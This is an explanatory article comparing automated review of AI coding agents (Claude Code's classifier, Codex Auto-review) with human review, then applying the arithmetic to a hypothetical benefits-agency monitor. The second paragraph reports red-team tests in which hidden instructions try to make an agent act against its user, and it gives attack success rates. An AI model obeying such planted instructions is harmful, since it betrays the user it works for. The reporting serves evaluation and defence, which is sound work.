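Machine review improved after testing. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried simulated attacks on the classifier, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. It also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, which suggests that the developers hadn't merely fixed the examples they were given.

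OpenAI's competing tool, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic had hired, tested both tools with hidden instructions meant to make the agent act against its user. With Codex, 19 per cent of attempts succeeded without automatic review and about 6 per cent with it. With Claude Code in auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three models. But fewer than one in a thousand had succeeded even without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of how much the classifier contributed. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, so the Codex results may no longer apply.

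Claude Code hasn't removed people entirely. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises users to check high-stakes changes themselves. Users seem to pay more attention when the question is worth asking, since they rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of its individual requests. It would be sensible for people to approve plans and software to check the many small steps.

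### Machine review in the benefits agency

When the classifier wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way and the user loses little. The user chose the tool, knows what they wanted the agent to do, and can switch the mode off. A benefits claimant can't switch off the agency's monitor, and if it wrongly flags her payment, she may have no money for rent.

A wrong block is also a bigger problem for the agency if no caseworker can resolve it. If the monitor automatically reversed every decision it flagged, it would correct 1,600 wrong decisions but overturn 4,900 right ones. With the 400 errors it would miss, that makes 5,300 wrong decisions a month, compared with 2,000 without a monitor.

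A monitor that still caught 80 per cent of errors would leave fewer total errors than the caseworkers if its false-alarm rate fell below about 0.5 per cent. At the classifier's rate of 0.4 per cent, it would turn only 392 right decisions into wrong ones, and the agency would have 792 errors a month, compared with 929 with caseworkers. A classifier for computer commands might not do as well on payslips, but the agency can measure this before it removes anyone.

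The table compares the three designs using the agency's invented figures. Those figures leave out mistakes in the rule itself, which none of the designs would catch.

| | No review | Machine review alone | Layered design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finds nothing, so 2,000 errors remain | 5,300 errors with the present monitor, or 792 with a 0.4% false-alarm rate | 929 errors, including those that caseworkers add |
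| Cost | No checking costs, but possibly large refunds and compensation later | Little per decision, plus testing and maintenance | About 1,083 caseworker hours a month, plus samples and appeals |
| Speed | Immediate | Almost immediate | Almost immediate for 93,500 decisions, slower for the 6,500 flagged ones |
| Contestability | No human hearing unless the agency adds appeals | No human hearing unless the agency adds appeals | A caseworker can ring the claimant about a flagged decision, and any claimant can appeal to a panel |
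| Answerable party | The managers who chose the software and its rules | The managers who approved the monitor, its threshold and its definition of an error | Caseworkers for errors they had the information, time and authority to stop, and managers for the rest |
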